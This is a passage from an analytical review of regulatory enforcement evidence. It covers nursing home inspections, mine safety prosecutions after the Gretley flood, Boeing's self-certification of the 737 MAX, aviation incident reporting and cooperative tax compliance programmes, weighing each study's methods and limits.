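Homes whose directors thought the process fairer did not improve significantly more than the others. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, before they take it seriously. The estimate for fairness was well below that, and it was still not significant when Makkai and Braithwaite took praise out of the model.

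This doesn't show that fairness makes no difference. With a standard error of .20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .54. At the top of that range, a home whose director rated the process three points fairer on the ten-point scale would gain about 1.6 points out of 31, a worthwhile improvement. The sample also contained little unfairness. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that impartiality or respect for rights might matter more where firms have serious complaints about them.

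### The finding on control

When Makkai and Braithwaite tested the facets separately, only control was significantly associated with improvement. Homes did better over time if their directors felt they had some control over the process, after allowing for praise and expected sanctions. This fits Thibaut and Walker's original work, which put control at the centre of procedural justice.

Inspectors negotiated with staff before settling the ratings, so a persuasive director might have both felt in control and won a higher rating without any change in the care. Makkai and Braithwaite call this alternative explanation "obvious and strong", but argue that independent raters agreed too closely for inspectors to have been giving very different ratings to directors who pushed harder.

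That answer is good but may be incomplete. The independent nurses rated each home on the day of the inspection, but much of the bargaining came later. If the reliability check compared the nurses' ratings with the teams' provisional ones, it can't rule out changes made at the later meeting. The worry is mainly about bargaining at the second inspection, because a director who persuaded the team to raise its ratings at the first would have given the home an inflated starting score, making later improvement harder to show.

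Timing is also a problem, because directors answered the control questions after the second inspection. Those whose homes had just improved may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. The weak link between the second score and satisfaction suggests that good results didn't affect directors' opinions very much, but it doesn't rule this bias out.

The result could also be due to chance. Testing six unrelated facets at the usual 5% threshold gives roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one effect that isn't real. Makkai and Braithwaite can reply that they expected control to be the facet that mattered, based on theory and on watching 58 inspections.

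Even if the effect is real, it isn't clear which kind of control caused it. Two of the three statements in the measure were about voice, meaning whether inspectors had given directors enough opportunity to give their views and had taken notice of them. The third was about whether the director's comments had influenced the final ratings, which is closer to power over the decision. Makkai and Braithwaite wanted future research to separate the two, ideally in experiments. The difference matters to regulators because they can listen to every firm but can't let every firm help decide its own rating.

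### Praise, trust and disapproval

Praise has the strongest result in the table. Inspectors reported how often they used eight approaches, such as giving credit where it was due, praising improvement generously, and telling managers they had noticed them putting residents first. A team score one standard deviation above average on this scale was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points out of 31, which is modest but about a third of the standard deviation between homes at the first inspection.

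The measure has an advantage over the fairness questions because it came from the inspectors, so a director who was pleased with a good score couldn't have affected it. Inspectors were also describing their general habits, so one improving home is unlikely to have changed their answers much. But nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) says that the researchers were unable to run randomised trials of regulatory methods. A team that praised a lot may have differed from other teams in experience, skill or the homes it visited, and the statistical controls could account for only some of these differences.

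Praise is also different from procedural fairness, because an inspector can hear the manager out and get every rating right without praising anything. Among these teams, praise correlated at only .18 with directors' overall ratings of fairness. Praise fits better with partnership treatment, which involves advice and a presumption of good faith.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) reported that nursing homes improved after encounters in which managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai took this as support for starting with trust, as the enforcement pyramid recommends. However, inspectors were more distrustful of homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. Trust may have helped homes to improve, but inspectors may also have been good at spotting homes that would have improved anyway.

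Another 1994 analysis from the project is more informative about leniency. It tested Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming, in which someone in authority makes clear that an act was wrong but still treats the offender as a decent person who can put it right. Stigmatising shaming treats the offender as a bad person. For example, a reintegrative inspector might tell a director that leaving a resident in a wet bed is unacceptable in a home that cares as much as hers does, while a stigmatising inspector might tell her that this is what he expected from a place like hers.

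Compliance improved significantly in homes visited by teams with a reintegrative outlook, which disapproved of violations but showed respect, and fell in homes visited by more stigmatising teams. Homes visited by tolerant and understanding teams, which tended to make allowances, came in between, so gentleness alone does not explain the results. The effect was stronger where the home and the inspection team depended on each other, and absent where they had no such tie. This is similar to what one would expect from Tyler and Mentovich's claim that people respond to fair treatment from groups they feel they belong to.

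The findings on control, praise, trust and respectful disapproval all come from the same set of inspections and probably overlap, so they are weaker evidence that partnership works than four separate confirmations would be. An inspector who praises a home is likely also to trust it and listen to its director. If homes with good inspectors improved for some unrelated reason, all four findings could be wrong.

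### American homes and the fairness of citations

American nursing homes are a useful comparison because their inspectors have a reputation for being punitive. Inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year to check more than 180 federal and state standards, and penalties range from compulsory staff training to fines and exclusion from public funding. Critics complain that the system treats homes as inherently bad, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong looks careless.

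Amirkhanyan, Meier and O'Toole (2017), in *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket*, surveyed nursing home managers in early 2013 and received usable answers from 717 homes, a response rate of 25%. They compared the answers with official counts of violations, so a manager's optimism couldn't bias both measures. Homes that took part had slightly better records than the industry as a whole.

The survey measured what Amirkhanyan and colleagues call the legitimacy of regulation by asking managers how far they agreed with three statements:

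- The number of violations at the latest inspection was a fair measure of the home's quality.
- The home's own performance standards were similar to the state's.
- The state inspectors had done a good job.

Homes whose managers scored about one standard deviation higher on this scale had 0.65 fewer violations, compared with an average of 5.9. The analysis controlled for violations at the previous inspection, size, staffing, local poverty and several measures of management quality. In a model designed for count data, the same difference in legitimacy was associated with 24% fewer violations in nonprofit homes, 14% fewer in for-profit homes and 8% fewer in public homes, though the result for public homes was not statistically significant.

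Amirkhanyan and colleagues suggest that public homes may already be committed to regulation, so a manager's experience of inspectors matters less. This could be right, but the difference between 14% and 8% is about the size of the statistical error in either figure, which is too small to conclude that fairness matters to for-profit homes and not to public ones.

It is also hard to tell how much of the result is about fairness, because the scale also measures the inspectors' competence and the home's own use of the standards. A home that already checks itself against the state's standards should have fewer violations whether or not its manager likes the inspectors. Even the statement about fairness is about whether the count was right, so it is closest to the accuracy facet. Accuracy did not predict improvement in Australia, and a manager could agree with the count without having had a chance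 to argue the home's case.

A more serious problem is that some managers must have been rating the same inspection that produced the violations in the study. The survey ran from January to May 2013 and asked about the latest inspection, while the violations came from inspections in late 2012 and 2013. A manager who has just received two citations will find it easier to call the number fair than one who has just received fifteen. Amirkhanyan and colleagues argue that controlling for past violations deals with this, but those violations came from an earlier inspection, in 2010 or 2011, so they can't correct for a manager's reaction to the latest one.

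Nursing homes that had more frequent contact with government agencies had slightly more violations and lower quality ratings, although the link with violations was only marginally significant in one model and absent in another. It is more likely that agencies contact homes after complaints, or that homes in trouble contact the agencies, than that contact worsens compliance. Frequency of contact is therefore a poor measure of whether a regulator treats a home as a partner.

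### Compliance for the inspector's benefit

All these studies measure compliance through inspections, and homes can do well in inspections without improving care. *Regulating Aged Care* uses the term ritualism for following the approved procedure while losing sight of its purpose. One of its examples is a home in a large American city where the researchers saw a rat and staff had kept no medication sheets for a month. Earlier enforcement had required the home to put goals in residents' care plans, and it had written goals that residents could hardly fail to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week."

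The inspectors thought the home should probably close. But a lawyer for another facility had recently given them a hard time, and they responded weakly to avoid a repeat. Braithwaite and colleagues describe this inspection as ritualistic too, since both sides went through the motions and the residents were no better off.

Homes can also make real improvements that don't last. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses daily payroll records from almost every American nursing home. On the day homes responded most strongly to an inspection, the average home added 10.2 nurse hours and 6.6 nurse assistant hours. Admissions fell by 9%. Temporary discharges, in which a patient leaves but returns within two weeks, rose by 4%, so the larger staff had fewer people to look after.

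Nearly all of this disappeared once the inspectors left, and staff hours returned to normal or slightly below it the next day. The increase in hours was larger in for-profit homes and in homes with poor earlier ratings, which is consistent with managers protecting their reputation.

Inspectors still rank homes in roughly the right order, even though they see the homes at their best. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived nearer to highly rated homes with patients who lived nearer to poorly rated ones, since distance affects which home people choose but should have little to do with how ill they are. They estimated that going to a highly rated home reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The link between ratings and survival was stronger for homes that did less to look better for inspections.

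Although Chen and Dillender didn't ask managers about fairness, their results bear on the American survey. A manager who respects the standards might run a better home all year, or might just prepare more carefully for inspectors. Either way, the violation count would be lower. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare managers' opinions with staffing in an ordinary week.

Chen and Dillender followed nursing homes after 14 types of citation and found that some types led to lasting improvements. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines seemed to have little effect. Penalties may therefore matter more than the Australian interviews suggest. But a clear citation also gives a manager better information about what to fix, and the effects of the fine and the information are hard to separate here.

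For *How enforcement shapes compliance with legal rules*, Lai (2024) interviewed eleven people in 2021 and 2022 about nursing home regulation in Ontario. They came from associations of homes, advocacy groups, unions and professions such as law. They said the regulator treated homes in much the same way however well or badly they performed. It could fine a home, withhold its funding, bring in a temporary manager or revoke its licence, but it didn't impose progressively tougher measures when problems persisted. Lai concludes that enforcement had little impact on how homes responded to the rules.

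Inspectors were also missing a lot. Nearly all of Ontario's 626 homes had a comprehensive inspection each year from 2015 to 2017, but only 329 had one in 2018 and 27 in 2019. By then, 97% of inspections were reactive, prompted by, for example, a complaint or a serious incident. Homes had little reason to expect that anyone would discover a violation, let alone punish it.

Eleven interviews can't measure compliance across a province, and the Ontario case fits deterrence theory about as well as it fits the enforcement pyramid, since both would predict poor compliance when detection is unlikely and sanctions go unused. Residents' families couldn't put pressure on the homes either, because residents had nowhere else to go. The case is most useful as a check on the findings about praise and trust from Australia, where inspectors visited every home in the study and rated it on every standard.

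## How have persuasion and prosecution worked in mining and aviation?

Mines inspectors in New South Wales, Australia, visit most sizeable mines about every six weeks, which is often enough for the repeated game with managers that the enforcement pyramid depends on. Over about twenty years, the inspectorate tried two nearly opposite approaches. Until the late 1990s, it advised managers and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. After a disaster in 1996, it began to prosecute companies and managers routinely when miners died.

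Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, studied the change mainly through interviews. They did 151 at 13 mines belonging to three coal companies, split about evenly between managers and workers. They also interviewed 12 people from corporate management, ten inspectors and eight union officials. Nobody had done the same interviews before the disaster, so their account of the earlier period relies on a 1984 parliamentary inquiry, other published work and people's memories. Managers who dislike prosecution may remember that period too favourably. The coal industry's research programme paid for part of the work.

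### Friendly inspectors at Baryulgil

A 1984 inquiry examined an asbestos mine at Baryulgil, where asbestos-related disease had killed several people. Inspectors had evidence of gross breaches of the asbestos regulations but did not prosecute. They also routinely told managers about visits in advance, which gave managers time to clean up and hide the worst breaches. Neil Gunningham, who had advised the inquiry on workplace safety, later called the inspectorate "toothless, passive and acquiescent". Regulatory capture can take this form even when no one takes a bribe.

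Relations between inspectors and managers were excellent in these years. Gunningham and Sinclair found no sign, in documents or interviews, that trust between them was ever at risk. If surveyed, the managers would probably have rated the inspectorate as fair, since it consulted them and took their word. A firm can therefore think well of its regulator and still commit serious violations, at least where the regulator never uses its powers.

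John Braithwaite's book *To Punish or Persuade*, published a year after the inquiry, examined safety enforcement in coal mines. He drew on official reports of mine disasters, which often found that someone had broken safety law, and on American companies with unusually good safety records. He argued for combining persuasion with punishment, an approach he and Ayres later developed into the enforcement pyramid. The New South Wales inspectorate used only persuasion. *Prosecution for OHS Offences* (Gunningham, 2007) reports that 33 people died in the state's coal mines in the seven years before the 1996 disaster, and that none of those deaths led to a prosecution.

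### The flood at Gretley

At about 5.30 on the morning of 14 November 1996, four men were cutting a tunnel at the Gretley coal mine when they broke through into an abandoned mine full of water. The water drowned all four men and threw their machine, which weighed at least 35 tonnes, 17.5 metres back down the tunnel. Their plan showed the old workings more than 100 metres away, but the real distance was 7 or 8 metres when the shift began.

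Staunton, the judge who led the official inquiry, traced the error to the government department that employed the inspectors (*Report of a formal investigation under Section 98*). The department held an 1892 copy of the old mine's plan, drawn in red and black. Someone there assumed that the colours stood for two layers of coal and drew a separate plan for each. A file in the state archives would have shown that the colours came from two surveys of the same layer.

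The mine's surveyors trusted the new plans because they came from the department. When the company applied to mine near the old workings, the chief inspector in turn accepted its plan because the company's surveyor had certified it. Staunton also found that the chief inspector preferred self-regulation to telling companies what to do. The inspector had noticed that the application contained no risk assessment and thought the company was unlikely to do one unless he ordered it, but he did not order one.

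The company missed warnings of its own. Ten days before the flood, a junior supervisor called McLean saw water gathering in the tunnels and asked the mine manager whether the old mine was close. The manager, who had a district inspector with him, said it was about 200 metres away. McLean reported more water the day before the men died. By then mine management had decided to drill ahead of the tunnel as a precaution, but the drilling hadn't started.

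### Prosecution and the loss of information

The inquiry called for timely prosecution of mining companies and senior officials, and the main mining union pressed the state's Labor government to act. The government set up a separate Investigations Unit, staffed largely by former police officers. In 2004 a court convicted two companies, two former managers and a surveyor over Gretley, though the surveyor later won his appeal. International Coal News reported fines of A$1.47 million for the company and A$102,000 in total for the managers.

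Gunningham and Sinclair count 33 successful mining prosecutions from 1999 to August 2008. *Report on Conduct of NSW DPI Mine Safety Investigators*, an official review (Jennings, Robson and Buffier, 2007), counts 39 by the end of 2007. Either number is a large increase from almost none.

Almost every manager whom Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed thought the new policy unjust. The Gretley defendants had argued that they were entitled to rely on the department's plans, but the court held that they should have done their own research. The department faced no charges, though World Socialist Web Site (2000) reported that even the families' lawyer, Peter Hall, thought there were legal grounds to prosecute it. Managers elsewhere complained more broadly that the law let the state prosecute conscientious people for honest mistakes.

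Individuals faced a smaller risk of prosecution than many managers believed. Jennings and colleagues report that prosecutors had charged 70 parties, including 23 individuals, since July 1999. Courts had convicted and fined five of the 23 and found the case proven against another four without recording a conviction. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against eight, and six cases were still pending. Only about 5% of reported incidents went to the Investigations Unit, and ordinary inspectors handled the rest with notices and advice.

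But managers acted on what they believed. Inspectors told Gunningham and Sinclair that people at mines had once answered questions openly and handed over documents, but were now guarded. One said that managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10 to 20% of the time. The coal company Xstrata complained that prosecutions delayed learning from fatal accidents by more than two years, because the people involved kept quiet until the case ended. Inspectors became defensive too, and many stopped giving practical advice in case a company later used it as a defence in court.

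Managers had a reason to exaggerate these effects because employers were campaigning to weaken the law, but inspectors, who had no such reason, described the same loss of information. Even the mining union, which supported prosecution, told Jennings and colleagues that companies might be less forthcoming when what they said could lead to charges. Because all three groups raised it, the loss of information is the best-supported finding of the case.

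Companies also had reasons besides prosecution to mistrust the department. They believed that it had promised to approve some diesel equipment and then gone back on its word, and that some inspectors had put managers' private remarks into official letters. A regulator could avoid both practices without prosecuting less. A minority of inspectors, who worked much as the pyramid recommends, kept the trust of their mines under the new policy.

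### The case for prosecution

The unions thought the department still prosecuted too little, and in submissions to the *NSW Mine Safety Review* (Wran and McClelland, 2005) they called its record "appalling" given the number of accidents. They also said that contract workers, about a third of the industry, were afraid to raise safety concerns. Wran and McClelland caution that most of what they heard was untested, but if the unions were right, a good relationship between inspectors and managers would do little for these workers.

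Bereaved families wanted someone held accountable for the deaths. The Mining and Energy Union quotes its president, Tony Maher, on the Gretley families' seven-and-a-half-year ordeal before the convictions. International Coal News reported that the mine managers' association called the delay a disgrace because it left the accused and their families under stress for years. For the bereaved, a trial could be worthwhile even if it made no other mine safer. Gunningham and Sinclair don't reject this, but they think prevention should take priority over accountability when the two conflict.

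*Board of Inquiry Mine Safety Enforcement Policy* (Macken, 2007) reports that the main mining union objected to prosecutors' concentration on the most serious cases. The department's own coal inspectors agreed, and wanted prosecutions for low- and mid-range offences as well. In this respect, the union wanted something closer to the enforcement pyramid than the existing system, which had little between a notice to fix a fault and a full criminal case.

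Gunningham adds that the state rarely prosecuted anyone for exposing workers to serious danger unless somebody was hurt. A careful manager might therefore be prosecuted after one accident, while a reckless manager who was lucky would not be. This is unfair and weakens deterrence, because a manager who takes a risk will usually escape prosecution. Gunningham wants prosecutors to consider the size of the risk, the firm's record and how much it was to blame, whether or not anyone was injured.

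### Did fewer miners die?

Deaths in the state's coal mines fell sharply after the new policy began. Jennings and colleagues count 101 deaths from 1980 to 1999, about five a year, and 11 in the policy's first nine years. At the old rate there would have been about 45, so the fall is too large to be due to chance.

No study isolates the effect of prosecution, however. In the same years the state introduced new safety laws, increased inspections and audits, and moved mines towards formal risk management. Some improvements clearly had other causes. In the opal fields at Lightning Ridge, about one miner a year had been dying, and nobody died in the seven years after a safety course began. Coal mining had also long been getting safer. International Coal News reported that the state's coal-mining fatality rate had fallen 89% since the late 1970s, and concluded that the improvement did not correlate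 with the prosecution policy.

Judging by the figures, prosecution is unlikely to have made mines much more dangerous, but it may have slowed improvements in safety. Gunningham and Sinclair concede that they have no credible statistics on how the mistrust affected safety. International Coal News reported research, apparently from the same project, in which mistrust of inspectors was more evident in New South Wales than in neighbouring Queensland, where prosecutions in coal mining were almost unknown. That supports the link between prosecution and mistrust, but it doesn't show whether injuries also differed.

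### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

At Gretley the regulator accepted a plan because the firm had certified it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, went further and let a firm's employees do part of the FAA's job. The FAA has to confirm that every new aircraft design meets safety rules, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and the law allows it to delegate. Under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the employees who approved technical work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

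Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and let it act on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transport committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report of September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled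 their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Boeing's silence was only part of the problem, since even a completely honest firm would have faced a regulator that didn't share information between its own offices. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of the software, but key certification engineers did not.

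A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical of the FAA, concluding in January 2020 that the agency had followed its procedures and that delegation was an effective system. This verdict and the more critical one could both be right, because an agency can follow its procedures and still miss a dangerous design if those procedures don't make anyone independent question the firm's assumptions. A serious argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, but it is difficult to make sure that they tell the FAA what they know when the news is bad for Boeing.

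Congress tightened the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer picks for this role and assign them FAA advisers. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and supervisors who interfere with delegated staff face civil penalties. But Boeing still does much of the work. In February 2024 an expert panel, set up under the same law, found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' chances to interfere or retaliate, but had not removed them all.

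The FAA also found sanctions it could use without shutting down Boeing, one of the world's two main makers of large airliners. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. After a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024, it stopped Boeing from increasing production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates again on alternate weeks. These measures belong in the middle of the pyramid, where New South Wales had very few sanctions. They cost the firm money and cause delays, and the FAA can relax them as the firm improves.

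In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the software. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and less than a tenth of it a criminal fine. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, over the objections of bereaved families. The Gretley managers, by contrast, were prosecuted for trusting a wrong plan. A firm can avoid a charge like Boeing's by telling the truth, so a prosecution of this kind gives other firms less reason than the Gretley case to fear talking to an inspector.

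### Protection in exchange for reports

American aviation has also tried to make it safer to admit mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

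The FAA started a scheme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. NASA removes the names and passes on what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

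Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a mistake on its own. A New South Wales mine manager who told an inspector about the mistake made discovery almost certain and might have given the inspector evidence to prosecute him. A pilot who reports to NASA leaves the chance at 10% and no longer has to fear a penalty if the FAA finds out. This protection is attractive only because the FAA punishes pilots who don't report. Baryulgil's managers would have gained nothing from it, since nobody was going to punish them.

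Gunningham and Sinclair cite Braithwaite's view that air safety has succeeded partly because its institutions aim to correct mistakes instead of punishing them. This is plausible, but better engines, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer, so we can't tell from the safety record how much pilots' reports contributed. Because pilots choose what to report, the number of reports is also a poor guide to how often something goes wrong.

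The mining industry had a similar arrangement on a small scale. Engineering inspectors in New South Wales met engineers from the mines in their district, usually every quarter, and took no minutes so that people could raise problems without fear of prosecution. According to the inspectors, 95 to 100% of those invited came, and the discussions were frank. During the same years, senior managers and the mines inspectorate were barely on speaking terms.

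A promise not to blame people who report incidents is useful only if they believe it. *A Cluster of Mistrust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2011) describes an Australian coal mine where the company had made this promise. Workers there, including some who operated large vehicles, sometimes fell asleep for a moment at work, but they hid these lapses because they thought they would lose their jobs.

Firms can also abuse the protection. An American airline can escape a fine if it promptly discloses an inadvertent violation to the FAA and corrects it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline accepted its assurance that it had dealt with the violation, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for days, on more than 1,400 flights. The supervisor was unusually close to the airline,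 whose liaison to the FAA had once worked for him as an inspector. The matter became public because two FAA inspectors took it to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

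## Do tax authorities gain compliance by treating firms as partners?

Tax auditors can measure a firm's non-compliance in money, which mines inspectors can't do. In April 1998 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) adopted a version of the enforcement pyramid called the Compliance Model, first for small building and construction firms and later for all its work. Builders were a difficult group to start with. *Organisational Capacity for Responsive Regulation* (Shover, Job and Carroll, 2001) reports that the industry norm was to take cash for weekend jobs and not declare it, and that owners commonly distrusted the government and feared the ATO.

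### Australia's Compliance Model

The base of the ATO's pyramid was education, help with record keeping and better service. The next levels up were "real time reviews" of a firm's books, then audits with or without a penalty, and finally prosecution. The ATO matched these responses to taxpayers' attitudes, which ranged from willing cooperation to resistance and disengagement.

The reviews were the main new measure. A review usually covered the previous three months, whereas an audit could take months and go back years. The officer showed the owner how to keep proper records and invited him to correct his earlier returns if the officer found a significant discrepancy. If the cheating looked deliberate, the officer could still refer the case for audit or prosecution. The ATO recorded 7,515 reviews in 1998 and 1999.

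Shover and colleagues interviewed 26 field managers and staff at five offices. They also emailed a survey to the 260 people who had worked on the building project, and 84 replied. Senior managers had backed the new approach with money and training, and had attended the training course themselves. But they had consulted staff very little. One employee recalled getting two days to comment, then another week after people complained.

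Many staff at first thought the ATO was going soft. Most of those who began without strong views came to like the model more with experience, partly because some had hated how aggressive audits were. But they still doubted its premise. About 72% of those surveyed agreed that fear of penalties does more for tax compliance than conscience and citizenship do. Others said they had always worked the way the model described, which made Shover and colleagues wonder how much the staff's work had changed.

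The researchers also interviewed 27 owners of building firms, many of whom spoke well of their recent dealings with the ATO. One said that auditors had treated him "like a common criminal" about ten years earlier, and that his attitude had since changed completely. When the interviewer asked whether getting older had anything to do with it, he said it most certainly had. At most 5% of the firms they contacted gave an interview, and owners with undeclared income were presumably the least likely to agree.

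Nobody knows whether builders paid more of the tax they owed. The ATO pointed to a rise in reported income, but the economy and overall tax revenues were also growing. The ATO hadn't planned an evaluation at the start, its records of the reviews were inconsistent, and in 1999 it moved many of the project's staff to prepare for a new sales tax. Shover and colleagues concluded that the ATO would probably never know with any confidence how well the project had worked.

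### Investors who refused to pay

The ATO was much less gentle in another campaign that began in 1998. During the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians had put money into schemes that gave them large tax deductions, totalling more than A$4 billion. The ATO decided that they had done so mainly to avoid tax. It cancelled deductions going back up to six years and sent new bills, with interest and penalties, to about 42,000 people. Murphy and Harris (2007) report in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* that the average bill was said to exceed A$75,000 and that investors had two weeks to pay.

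Many had bought the schemes on their accountant's advice, as a legal way to pay less tax, and were furious at the implication that they were cheats. In January 2002 more than half were still refusing to settle. A parliamentary committee criticised the ATO's heavy-handed tactics, and the ATO eventually waived the penalties and interest.

Murphy (2004), in *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, asked whether these people were resisting because of the money or because they no longer trusted the ATO. She sent a survey to a random sample of 6,000 of them and received 2,292 usable replies, a response rate of 43%. She concluded that trust mattered, as Tyler's account of legitimacy would predict. Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler (2010), in *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance*, summarise her finding as high trust resulting in low resistance.

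The phrase "resulting in" is too strong for a single survey taken more than three years into a dispute, because anyone who had decided to fight the ATO had good reason to think badly of it. Refusing to pay also turned out to be profitable, and an investor who cared only about money might have done the same, especially once he noticed how many others were refusing.

Murphy and Harris tested Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming with another survey, of 652 people whom the ATO had penalised over the schemes. Those who felt the ATO had treated them with respect reported less non-compliance afterwards than those who felt stigmatised. The correlation was −.21, and anger and a sense of grievance accounted for about a third of it. Feeling ashamed made no direct difference, although people who wanted to put matters right reported better compliance. Together, these factors explained only 7%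 of the variation in reported non-compliance.

The measure of non-compliance is weaker than it sounds. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about how the ATO's action had affected them, such as "I no longer declare all my income." Another was about feeling more defiant towards the ATO, which is an attitude rather than an offence. The wording also made it easy for angry respondents to blame the ATO for whatever they now did. Most respondents denied having become less honest, and the average score was 1.79, where 2 meant "disagree". Murphy and Harris warn that the data can't show the direction of the relationship.

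Both surveys covered individual taxpayers, so the results are only indirect evidence about firms. They may be a fair guide to how a self-employed plumber would respond. A company's tax director is in a different position, because the ATO's letter isn't a personal accusation of cheating and the money isn't his.

### Trust, power and the slippery slope

Murphy contrasted trust with financial calculation. In 2008 the psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl combined the two in their "slippery slope framework". Its first element is power, meaning taxpayers' belief that the authority can detect and punish evasion. Power produces enforced compliance, in which people pay because they feel they have to. The second is trust, the belief that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. Trust produces voluntary compliance, in which people pay because they think they should.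 A country can collect its taxes if either power or trust is high, but compliance falls if both decline.

Trust and power also affect each other. Honest firms may trust an authority more if it catches cheats, and less if it treats every firm as a suspect. Firms that trust the authority may also feel less coerced.

Dutch researchers tested the framework in 2014 by surveying senior tax staff at large organisations, and described the results on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. Staff at 271 of the 350 organisations approached responded. Those who trusted the tax authority more reported more voluntary compliance, which was associated with better filing and payment and less use of risky tax structures, but not with whether the organisation explored the limits of tax law. Staff who thought the authority more powerful reported less voluntary compliance and no more enforced compliance.

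The researchers suggest that coercion might not work on large companies because managers may benefit from underpaying tax while the owners bear the penalty, and a manager may have left by the time anyone finds out. If this is right, the deterrence formula needs a separate calculation for the managers who make the decision, since they don't pay the expected fine.

They had also expected trust to help less where the authority seemed weak, but its link with voluntary compliance was weaker where the authority seemed powerful. This seems to count against Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that persuasion works better with severe sanctions in reserve. But only 34 organisations were in the high-power group, and some may have thought the authority powerful because it had already caught them breaking the rules. Managers also reported every measure themselves, including those on risky tax structures,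 and managers who like to describe their firm as responsible may also say they trust the authority.

### The bargain offered to large companies

Several tax authorities now offer large companies a formal partnership, known as a cooperative compliance programme. Suppose a manufacturer sells a patent to its foreign subsidiary and isn't sure how much profit to declare. Normally it would choose a figure and file its return, and the authority might challenge the figure in an audit years later. In a cooperative programme, the company raises the question with the authority before filing, and they try to agree on the answer.

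The company has to know about its tax problems before it can disclose them, so these programmes require internal controls that catch errors and flag doubtful positions. In return, the authority resolves tax questions quickly and doesn't reopen them, according to *Cooperative compliance, tax control frameworks and perceived certainty about the tax position* (Goslinga, Siglé and Veldhuizen, 2019). *Risk Assessment in a Co-operative Compliance Context* (De Widt and Oats, 2017) adds that authorities promise light supervision to companies they consider low-risk and supervise high-risk ones more closely. The company may have to give up aggressive tax planning that would have saved it money.

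Under the Dutch programme, called horizontal monitoring, a company and the tax authority sign a covenant committing to trust, mutual understanding and transparency. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Promotion of tax compliance*, the covenant has no specific basis in tax law and works like a private contract, though the ordinary tax rules still apply.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began its Compliance Assurance Process in March 2005 with 17 companies and made it permanent for the 2012 tax year, when 178 took part. During the year, IRS staff and the company go through its important transactions together. After the company files its return, the IRS checks that it matches what the two sides agreed and looks for anything missed. A company with a good record can move to the program's third level, Compliance Maintenance, where the IRS adjusts how much it examines.

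### Faster answers in the United States

Companies get certainty sooner from such a programme, and they may spend less on disputes. Neither benefit means they pay more of the tax they owe. For example, an authority could give quick answers by agreeing to whatever companies proposed.

The US evidence is mostly about speed and cost. *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, cites IRS figures showing that the programme shortened audits for both the agency and firms. But the programme used substantially more staff hours than traditional audits and brought in less per hour, $2,939 compared with $8,448.

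Auditing an honest company brings in nothing, so the lower figure doesn't mean that participants cheated more or that the IRS let them off. But it does count against the idea that partnership saves the authority work. TIGTA was also concerned that hours spent on volunteers might reduce audits of companies that break the rules and stay out of the program.

The IRS reviewed the quality of these audits and scored those for the 2009 tax year at 98%. However, the score measured how well its staff had followed procedures, so it is weak evidence about the companies' tax. After a pilot lasting more than six years, the IRS still had no thorough plan for evaluating the programme. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in the same year that some of the programme's goals had no measure or target and that the data were incomplete.

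Austria started a pilot in 2011, also called horizontal monitoring. *The effects of cooperative compliance on firms' tax risk* describes a survey that asked company representatives why their firms joined and what followed. It covered how risky they thought their tax position was, how well they managed the risk and what compliance cost them. The answers can show whether a programme is worthwhile for companies, but not whether they pay the right amount of tax.

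### A Dutch test with real audits

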